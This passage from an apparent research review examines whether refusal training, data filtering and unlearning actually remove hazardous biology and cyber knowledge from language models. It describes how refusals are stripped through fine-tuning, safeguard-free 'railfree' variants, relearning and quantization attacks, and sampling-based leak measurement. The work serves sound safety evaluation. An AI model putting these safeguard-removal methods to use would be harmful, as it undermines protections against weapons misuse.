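| Model | Accuracy as released | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Compliance as released | Compliance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 57% | 2% | 58% |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 67% | 3% | 70% |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 73% | 0% | 73% |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82% | 82% | 18% | 78% |
| Llama 405B | 85% | 85% | 3% | 80% |
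| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 45% | 74% | 51% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 67% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 75% | 43% | 98% |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 82% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 84% | 21% | 92% |

In nine of the ten models, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, while compliance usually rose steeply. The knowledge behind these scores was therefore present in the released models. Determining whether refusal training had already lowered their accuracy by a few points would require testing their base models too.

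Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate how much dangerous help a model can give, and call the difference in this estimate before and after fine-tuning the safety gap. For Llama, the gap grew from 32 percentage points in the smallest model to 65 in the largest, but the 70B model had a slightly smaller gap than the 8B model because it complied with 18% of the requests even before fine-tuning.

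The product is only a rough guide, because accuracy and compliance are measured on different questions. A model might answer harmless multiple-choice questions correctly but make mistakes when it writes instructions. A model can also get some WMDP questions right without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, and that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options without the question. The smallest Llama's 57% is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, while the largest one's 85% is strong evidence.

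Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's writing. The fine-tuning lowered the quality score of Llama 8B's written answers to harmless trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70 but left its multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusal direction instead, the score was 0.92. A tester who relied on the fine-tuned model's written answers could have mistaken the damage for lost knowledge.

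### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made non-refusing versions of gpt-oss, a reasoning model, before releasing its weights in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, started from a nearly final version of the model with 120 billion parameters and added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. GPQA doesn't test dangerous knowledge, so the retained scores mainly show that the extra training did little general damage.

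Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist data and on using a web browser. On a free-response test about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused, while the fully trained version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. It still scored below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

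The researchers attribute most of the biology gains to the end of refusals and to the browser. Only the gains from ending refusals are evidence that the model already had the capability. A browser supplies knowledge from outside the weights, and the specialist data may have taught the model new facts. That data included the WMDP biology questions, so WMDP could no longer be used to measure what the model had known before. A study of worst-case risk doesn't need to separate these sources, since an attacker benefits wherever the knowledge comes from. A test of removal should compare the base model with a version trained only to comply, without a browser.

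The original model never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training it on 264 hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no version succeeded without hints. Further methods, such as training on another model's successful solutions, added at most four percentage points. These small gains make it less likely that the large gain on the biology test was a general effect of extra training. However, Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gains to earlier training. Most of the model's failures came from weaknesses in its general ability to work as an agent, such as poor time management, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively for that ability.

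They acknowledge that larger datasets or better tools might have brought out more capability. When an attempt to raise a score fails, the score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do, because a more skilful tester may be able to raise it.

### How developers and outside evaluators test

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of one OpenAI model that share a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) but differ in their safeguards. Some had full production safeguards, one had its biology classifiers switched off, and one was "railfree", with all safeguards off. Four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. These scores exclude refused questions, so they measure accuracy only on the questions each variant answered. Nearly equal accuracy with and without refusals is what we would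 expect if the capability is suppressed rather than removed.

Excluding refused questions can also distort such a comparison. In another assessment, SecureBio noted that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its tests. Their accuracy was measured only on the questions they answered, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. A railfree version avoids this problem because it answers every question.

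Refusal rates changed much more than accuracy did. On a benchmark about evading DNA order screening, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them, as did every version with production safeguards. The railfree version, which refused nothing, scored 69.8%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also describes tests with weaker safeguards. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training" to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. It tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated GPT-5.5's hacking capability separately from its safeguards. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models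 in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute stressed that the capability results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can access.

Testing a variant that doesn't refuse assumes that it has the same capabilities as the released model. If the variant went through less safety training, and the omitted training would have removed knowledge, the tests will overestimate the released model's capabilities. That error is on the cautious side for a developer estimating the worst case, but it makes the variant unsuitable for testing whether safety training removed anything. The tests can also underestimate the released model's capabilities if the process that stopped the refusals made the variant less capable. Readers can judge both risks if the developer reports how it made the variant and how the variant scored on harmless tasks.

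### Models that never read the material

The models in these tests had probably all been trained on relevant material before their refusal training. To see how a model behaves without such material, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

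The strict filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it labeled harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 WMDP biology questions that all three language models had answered correctly from the options alone, to reduce the effect of shortcuts. They also used a second format, in which the model scores each possible answer separately, without the others in its prompt.

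| Training data | Multiple choice, shortcut questions removed | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The filtered models scored about ten points above guessing on multiple choice, probably because of general biology knowledge, remaining shortcuts in the questions and some text that got through the filter. A tester who used 25% as the baseline would have concluded that the models had dangerous knowledge. When the models scored each answer separately, they did barely better than guessing.

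O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing post-training safeguards.

The experiment tested a fairly small capability. The unfiltered model scored only eight or nine points higher than the filtered ones on multiple choice, and it was far from the state of the art even for its size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.6% on the same questions. The models also had no chat training, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether someone could carry out a dangerous project. O'Brien and colleagues add that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little cost. Good training data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions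 cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A search tool could supply the same information. In the lasagne case, a model that has never seen the restaurant's recipe can still help a cook who pastes it into the conversation. A test for knowledge in the weights therefore has to exclude search tools and prompts that contain the answer.

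Filtering also does not work equally well for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can prevent a model from learning precise facts, but not from adopting a tone or attempting to comply, which require little specific knowledge.

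The amount of filtering matters too. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same reduction, to stop refusing, and found that the two performed similarly on biology.

A later study found that filtered models can catch up quickly by another measure. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted unseen medical papers as well as a model trained on the full corpus. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, one three-thousandth of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used.

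The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a novel, too short to cover much of medicine. The model probably learned mostly the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which would help it predict the next word but not answer questions about unfamiliar facts. So when testing whether training removed a capability, answers to specific questions are better evidence than how well the model predicts text on the subject.

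### Does further training teach or reveal?

A test that involves more training may teach the model the capability being tested. For example, if a model writes the restaurant's lasagne recipe after a tester fine-tunes it on Italian cookbooks, it may have learned the recipe from the cookbooks. Its success would show that the capability is easy to acquire, but not that the model had kept it.

Training on unrelated data is one way to answer the objection. Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on 1,000 examples with only safe replies, many of them refusals. These replies contain no weapons instructions, so they can't have taught the model any. Llama 8B's compliance with the biological weapons requests still rose from 0% to 86%, while its accuracy stayed at 73%.

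O'Brien and colleagues applied the same control to models whose knowledge they had tried to suppress with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning these models on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly raised their scores on the biological threat questions again. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the answers rather than learned them from Wikipedia.

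Training on related data can still be informative if the test covers different facts. A tester could train the model on five of the recipe's ten choices, such as the cheese and the cooking time, and ask about the other five. Any it gets right can't have come directly from the training data. But the choices in a recipe are related, so the model might infer some from the others. A comparison model should therefore get the same training and test. Greenblatt and colleagues found a similar effect with capabilities, where training a model to use one locked capability could also unlock others, even some with a different password.

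Giving both models the same training also shows how much the training itself teaches. Suppose the tested model and a comparison model both start at chance, and the tester fine-tunes both on the same cookbooks:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 25% | 66% | 41 points |
| Comparison model | 25% | 33% | 8 points |

The comparison model gained 8 points from training on the cookbooks. If the tested model learned about as much from them, its other 33 points came from knowledge it already had. O'Brien and colleagues ran a version of this control to check whether their filtered model scored lower only because it was unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. They trained it and the unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which they had removed biological threat material. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them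 stayed close to ten.

The calculation assumes that the two models learn equally fast, which may not be true. Glarou and Jaggi trained another model on the same filtered corpus, but every 50 steps they added a step that made medical text less probable. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with the unfiltered model. That was roughly 20 times as many as the model trained without those steps needed, so something other than missing knowledge slowed its learning.

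A model could therefore seem to have lost knowledge it still has if its earlier training also made it slow to learn. The tester can reduce this risk by trying several kinds of training, including some on unrelated data, and by continuing until the scores level off. If the tested model recovers much more than the comparison model in any of these runs, it has probably kept some of the knowledge. If it never does, the strength of the evidence for removal depends on how wide a range of methods was tried.

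## Testing claims that a model has unlearned something

Refusal training succeeds if a model rarely gives harmful answers, but a developer who says that a model has unlearned a restaurant's lasagne recipe is claiming that the recipe is no longer in the weights. The model should then behave like one trained from scratch without the recipe, not only in a single answer but also over thousands of samples and after further training.

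### How unlearning methods work

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually adjust the existing weights. They put the material the model should lose in a forget set and use a retain set of other material to protect the rest of its knowledge.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the weights to make each text in the forget set less probable. The push to lower a text's log-probability doesn't weaken as the text becomes less probable, so long training can wreck the model. A variant called GradDiff also trains normally on the retain set to limit the damage.

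Negative preference optimisation (NPO) eases off as the text becomes rarer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, give its loss as

(2/β) × log( 1 + ( P(y|x) / P₀(y|x) )^β )

where P₀ is the model before unlearning, y is the text to forget and x is its prompt. With β at 0.5, the push on the log-probability of y falls from 1 at the start to 0.18 once the text is 100 times rarer, and to 0.02 once it is 10,000 times rarer. This protects the rest of the model, but it also means that training makes little further effort to eliminate an answer that has become rare.

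Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the hidden state at one layer towards a fixed random direction for text in the forget set, and keeps it close to its original value for text in the retain set.

### Benchmarks and what they ask a model to forget

Researchers mostly test unlearning methods on three benchmarks. TOFU has questions about 200 invented authors, and MUSE-News has questions about news articles. For both, researchers fine-tune a model on the material and then try to make the model forget part of it. They can compare the result with a model retrained without that part, because repeating the fine-tuning takes little compute. WMDP, the proxy test for dangerous knowledge, covers material that models learn in their main training, so retraining a model without it would take far more compute.

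*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes between removing the influence of particular documents and removing a whole area of knowledge. TOFU and MUSE-News mainly test the first, while WMDP tests the second. A method that erases a few recently learned biographies may therefore fail on knowledge spread over thousands of documents.

Evaluators usually generate one answer per question with greedy decoding and compare it with the correct answer. A model passes if its most probable answer is wrong, even if the correct answer is the next most probable.

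### Bounding leaks by sampling

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) samples many answers instead of one and calculates an upper bound on the probability that an answer leaks the supposedly unlearned information. When each answer is scored as either a leak or not, the bound is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval. If none of 1,024 samples leaks, the bound at 99% confidence is 0.45%.

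Many scores are graded, such as ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that the score exceeds any threshold x:

P(score > x) ≤ observed share above x + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of samples and 1 − α is the confidence. The bound holds for all thresholds at once, but it is loose. At 99% confidence, 1,024 samples add 4.7 percentage points, so the bound can't fall below 4.7% even if no answer leaks. Reducing the added term to 0.1 points would take about 2.3 million samples. A tester who fixes one threshold in advance can turn the graded score into a yes-or-no result and reach a bound of 0.1% with about 4,600 samples.

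Scholten and colleagues applied the yes-or-no bound to a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the unlearning seemed to have worked. When they sampled answers instead, the upper bound on the probability of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. A bound that high requires about 80 of 1,024 samples to contain the keyword that counted as a leak, so leaks were common on those questions.

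The experiment had no comparison with a model that had never been trained on the books. A keyword can appear by chance, and a model could learn the main characters' names from newspapers. The result shows that greedy decoding missed correct answers, but it can't show how many of those answers came from the material the model was supposed to forget.

In a second experiment, Scholten and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three open models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B) and scored the answers with a toxicity classifier. The average score over 1,024 samples was well above the greedy answer's score in every model for the one request they show in detail. Across all 100 requests, the upper bounds also suggested much more risk than greedy decoding. But an upper bound always lies above the observed rate, so the higher averages are clearer evidence.

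All these samples used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, so the bounds hold only for that setting and don't cover leaks that begin with a token this setting discards.

Scholten and colleagues also add a term to the NPO loss that makes the model's answers about the forget set less varied, then switch to greedy decoding whenever the model is confident enough. Both steps reduce leaks under sampling. But switching the decoding method doesn't change the weights, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer may still have the right one stored.

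### The most revealing of k answers

A leak can matter even if it happens only once, so Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the worst of several answers. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals and define

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

where S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independent samples. A tester could draw k answers and take the highest score, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number, n, and average the highest score over every possible group of k. After sorting the scores from lowest to highest, with s₀ = 0, they calculate

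estimate = Σ ( s_j − s_(j−1) ) × ( 1 − C(j−1, k) / C(n, k) )

where the sum runs over j from 1 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. This estimate is unbiased and varies less than the highest score of a single batch.

Suppose a tester asks for the lasagne recipe five times and the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. For k = 2 there are ten possible pairs. Only the last two scores add anything to the sum:

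0.5 × (1 − 3/10) + 0.5 × (1 − 6/10) = 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55

Counting pairs gives the same result. Four pairs include the perfect answer and have a maximum of 1, three others include the half-right answer and have a maximum of 0.5, and the remaining three have a maximum of 0.

If each score is either 0 or 1 and c of the n answers leak, the estimate simplifies to 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and reported k up to 128. One leak among 200 answers gives a question a leak@128 of 64%, and two leaks give 87%, so the measure is very sensitive to false positives from the scoring program.

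An average over samples can hide the change that leak@k detects. On TOFU, an NPO model leaked on 19.0% of questions with greedy decoding and in 20.5% of samples. These rates are close because two opposite changes nearly cancelled. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

### Results by benchmark and decoding setting

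On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters and counted an answer as a leak if a language classifier judged that it implied the correct one. An earlier version of their study gives these leak@k scores for sampling from the full softmax at temperature 1:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.7% | 63.1% | 84.9% | 89.1% |
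| NPO | 20.4% | 47.3% | 68.7% | 74.3% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 37.6% | 55.7% | 61.0% |

The scores rose steeply with k for every unlearning method tested on TOFU and MUSE-News. Top-p mattered more than temperature. On TOFU, raising the temperature to 1 made little difference as long as p stayed at 0.2. This is expected, because top-p sampling at 0.2 picks the same token as greedy decoding whenever the most likely token has a probability above 0.2.

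On WMDP, leaks increased with k for an RMU model, but an NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26%, about chance, at every k and every decoding setting. The NPO model often wrote gibberish, and when Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that option 94.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the original model. A flat curve can therefore come from a model that has stopped answering properly.

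Multiple-choice questions are also a poor fit for leak@k because someone who picked one of four options at random would be right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. A rising curve on such questions is evidence of knowledge only if it rises faster than guessing would produce. Reisizadeh and colleagues also had the RMU model answer in its own words, and a second language model, acting as judge, again found more leaks under more random sampling. Guessing among options is therefore less likely to explain the whole increase, but the judge could give partial credit to responses that stated relevant facts without the answer.

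### Why the retrained model also leaks

One MUSE-News question is which number will replace 666 on a Polish bus route to the town of Hel. The answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, three unlearned models wrote irrelevant text, and the retrained model produced a string of meaningless codes. Among 64 samples at temperature 0.2, all four models, including the retrained one that had never seen the article, gave the right answer at least once.

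According to Reisizadeh and colleagues, unlearned models leak because sampling occasionally picks the first token of the forgotten answer, which makes the rest of the answer increasingly probable. In their example, the forgotten answer is the £45.50 cost of a driving test. Averaged over two leaking answers out of 500, the token probability rose from 0.18 for the 4 after the pound sign to 0.86 for the final 0.

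The example describes how a leak unfolds, but it doesn't show that the information survived unlearning. A model never trained on the price would also assign a high probability to a zero after "£45.5", because prices often end that way. A useful test would compare the probabilities of the less predictable digits in the unlearned and retrained models, but the example covers only the unlearned model.

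The explanation also doesn't account for the retrained model's answer about the bus, but guessing might. The question mentions 666, and a nearby number is a natural replacement. If one sample in five changed only the last digit, and picked the new digit at random, 669 would appear at least once in 64 samples 76% of the time. In two other examples from MUSE-News, the retrained model correctly said that hackers had stolen 100 gigabytes of data and that Vodafone would cut 11,000 jobs. Those figures are harder to guess, so the model may have learned them from other articles in its training data. A right answer alone is therefore no evidence that an unlearned model has retained the article it was meant to forget.

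TOFU's questions are about invented writers, so a model retrained without the data about them can't know the answers, yet its leak@128 was 61.0%. Some questions have few plausible answers, a name can suggest a nationality, and 128 attempts allow many different guesses. The classifier may also accept some answers that are only roughly right.

The retrained model's curve is therefore the baseline for unlearning. Relative to that baseline, the model unlearned with NPO kept 30% of the original model's advantage at k = 1 and 47% at k = 128. NPO removed or suppressed much of what the model had learned, but it worked better on typical answers than on rare ones. Its leak@128 of 74.3% would look like near-total failure without the baseline.

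Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but their comparison doesn't support this for every method. In the current version of the study, the retrained model has a leak@128 of 62.2% on TOFU, compared with 55.2% for BLUR-NPO, a variant that gives forgetting and retention separate priorities. If a method leaks less than a model that never learned the data, its leakage alone doesn't show that it failed to forget.

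The original model was also a weak test case. With greedy decoding, it answered only 34.3% of the questions correctly by the same measure, so any method had little knowledge to remove.

### Training on sampled leaks

Most unlearning methods train on a fixed forget set, so they may suppress one wording of an answer and leave others intact. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed a method called RULE to deal with this. After an initial round of unlearning, it works as follows on TOFU:

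1. Sample 20 answers to every question in the forget set and five to every question in the retain set.
2. Find the answers that imply the correct one.
3. Add those about forgotten authors to the forget set and the others to the retain set.
4. Train on the enlarged sets for five epochs (passes through the data), then repeat the process, for three rounds in total.

The earlier version of the study tried a single round with 32 samples per question. The unlearned model's leak@k was below the retrained model's at k = 1 (11.9% against 16.9%) and at k = 64 (54.6% against 55.7%), but above it at k = 128 (61.9% against 61.0%). A tester who looked only at k = 128 might have called the two models equivalent. But the unlearned model was less likely to answer correctly in a single try and caught up as the number of tries increased, as we would expect from suppression.

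RULE reduced leak@128 on TOFU to 4.1% and slightly improved performance on the retain set. (One table gives 83% for RULE combined with GradDiff, but the figures match those for GradDiff alone, so the label is probably a mistake.)

Very different models could score 4.1%. If every question still leaked about once in 3,000 samples, leak@128 would be about 4%, and 10,000 samples per question would produce the answer to 96% of them. If instead about 4% of the questions leaked often and the rest never did, the score would be the same but would hardly rise with more samples. More sampling could distinguish these cases, though questions with no observed leaks might still leak too rarely to detect.

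RULE's score is also far below the retrained model's 62.2%. A model with no knowledge of an author would sometimes guess right, so a model that almost never does is behaving as if it were trained to avoid the correct answers. RULE's training supplies the information needed to do this, because it uses the correct answers to identify leaks. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model never gives one of them, a user can infer that the missing answer is correct. The low score might instead mean that the model has become vague about these authors, as a model that refuses would be. In either case, the model differs from one that was never trained on the data.

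The MUSE-News result suggests that RULE's success depends partly on being tested with questions it has trained on. On TOFU, RULE trained on the questions later used in the test. For MUSE-News, Reisizadeh and colleagues had a language model write training questions from the forgotten articles and made sure that none overlapped with the test. RULE's leak score was 0.68. The two benchmarks use different scores, and MUSE-News gives credit for partly correct wording, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a method that had removed the articles' content should also do well on new questions about them, at least compared with a retrained model.

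### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

Sampling can miss very rare answers, so researchers also run relearning tests, in which they briefly train the unlearned model and check whether the knowledge returns. As with refusal-trained models, recovery is evidence of retained knowledge only if the recovered facts were absent from the new training data and a retrained model given the same training doesn't do as well.

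In 2024 Deeb and Roger used this design to test whether unlearning removes information from the weights, and found that training on some forgotten facts brought back similar ones. Ataee and Triantafillou list later studies in which knowledge returned after training on harmless data, and in one case after a single training step. They also cite a study in which knowledge returned after quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. Rounding adds no facts, so any knowledge that returns after it must already have been in the weights.

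Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, ran both kinds of test on facts about celebrities. They used several unlearning methods on a Llama 3.2 and a Qwen 2.5 model, each with 3 billion parameters, then trained the results on either 10% of the forget set or 1,000 general instructions unrelated to it. After training on part of the forget set, they tested only the remaining facts. The table gives accuracy on forgotten questions, which was 0% before this training:

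| Method | Llama, 10% of forget set | Llama, general instructions | Qwen, 10% of forget set | Qwen, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| GradDiff | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 15.3% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

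The highest figures are strong evidence of suppression, because learning one celebrity's nationality doesn't reveal another's and the general instructions contained none of the forgotten facts. The lower figures are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy on the forget set fell to 33%, the level of random guessing, but they report 0% accuracy before retraining, probably because they counted only questions the model got wrong after unlearning. If so, a model with no knowledge could answer up to about a third of them correctly by guessing differently after retraining, and guessing could explain every result in the second column.

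### Resistance to relearning

Yang and colleagues developed SSIUU, in the last row of the table, after measuring how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of a forgotten answer. They calculated this by multiplying the neuron's activity by the gradient of that probability. If unlearning erased an answer, the neurons that raise its probability should lose influence. In most of the models they examined, the larger change was that other neurons began to suppress the answer. Further training could weaken that suppression and let the answer return. SSIUU therefore adds a penalty that stops the suppression from growing, so training has to weaken the neurons that raise the answer's probability.

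SSIUU had the lowest recovery rate in every column, but often by a small margin. On Llama, the recovery rate after training on part of the forget set was 14.8% for SSIUU and 18.3% for NPO. Several percentages match fractions with small denominators, such as 4/27 for 14.8% and 1/21 for 4.8%, so they may rest on only a few dozen questions each. Four correct answers out of 27 are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 34%. Yang and colleagues also had no retrained model for comparison, because retraining Llama without particular celebrities is expensive. Their results support the claim that SSIUU resists relearning better than some other methods, but they don't establish that it removes the knowledge.

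In distillation, a developer trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model. The new network starts from random weights, so it can learn the recipe only from those outputs. If the unlearned model writes the recipe once in a billion completions, the training text almost certainly won't include it. But if the new network imitates the full list of token probabilities instead of sampled text, small differences in those probabilities could carry traces of the recipe. A distilled model therefore needs a relearning test too, and the extra round of training can be expensive.

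A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has broken it. Ataee and Triantafillou's TRIAGE framework is designed to detect this. It measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, using the average squared gradient of the prediction loss, and calculates how much unlearning changed these sensitivities. It does this for the forget set, for related material the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia.

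They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, and ran the same relearning procedure on the results. Eleven models from these tests fell into three groups:

| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on the forget set, small change on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
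| Large change on general text | Gradient ascent, GradDiff, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

The models in the top row regained almost nothing because they had lost nothing. Those in the bottom row also regained almost nothing. They scored no better than chance on the forget set, but unlearning had also badly damaged their general abilities. A tester who saw only the relearning scores might have mistaken gradient ascent for the most thorough method.

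The study reports that unlearning with RMU cut the model's accuracy by 48.4% of its original value. I estimate this as a drop of 27 to 29 percentage points, based on a comparison with the models that fell to chance. Relearning restored 27 points, nearly all of the lost accuracy.

 

The gain could in principle include newly learned facts, since these models had no retrained counterpart given the same training for comparison. The results also varied by model. RMU belonged in the top row for Qwen3-32B because it barely changed that model, so a successful test on one model doesn't show that a method works on another.

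Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that the change in sensitivity alone can't show whether knowledge has gone, because suppression can also produce a large change. To check more directly for damage, testers can teach the unlearned model something new and harmless, such as facts about invented cheeses, and compare its progress with an undamaged model's. If it learns about the cheeses at a normal speed but doesn't recover the recipe, its resistance to relearning is more likely to be real.

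### Which result supports which claim

For the lasagne recipe, a developer could obtain four results, each of which supports a stronger claim than the one above it:

| Result | Claim it supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| No leak under greedy decoding | The model's greedy answers to the tested questions don't reveal the recipe | Sampling reveals it often |
| No leak in 10,000 samples of a question | With 95% confidence, that question leaks at most three times in 10,000 at these settings | The model has the recipe but rarely writes it |
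| The same leak@k curve as a retrained model, within a margin fixed in advance | Up to the tested k, sampled answers reveal no more than guessing and general knowledge would | Further training would bring the recipe back |
| The same accuracy as a retrained model on held-out details, after both receive the same further training | None of the methods tried found any retained knowledge | A method or amount of training that nobody tried would find it |

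Comparisons with a retrained model have to check whether the unlearned model leaks too little as well as too much. RULE leaks very little on TOFU, but it fails the test of equal curves because it falls so far below the retrained model. The last result also requires that the model still work, because a model wrecked by gradient ascent could match a retrained model's low score without having forgotten anything selectively.

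Developers can usually make only the first two claims about dangerous knowledge learned in a model's main training, because they have no retrained model for comparison. Models trained on filtered data, like those O'Brien and colleagues built, can serve this purpose, but only at a scale where someone can afford to train the model twice.
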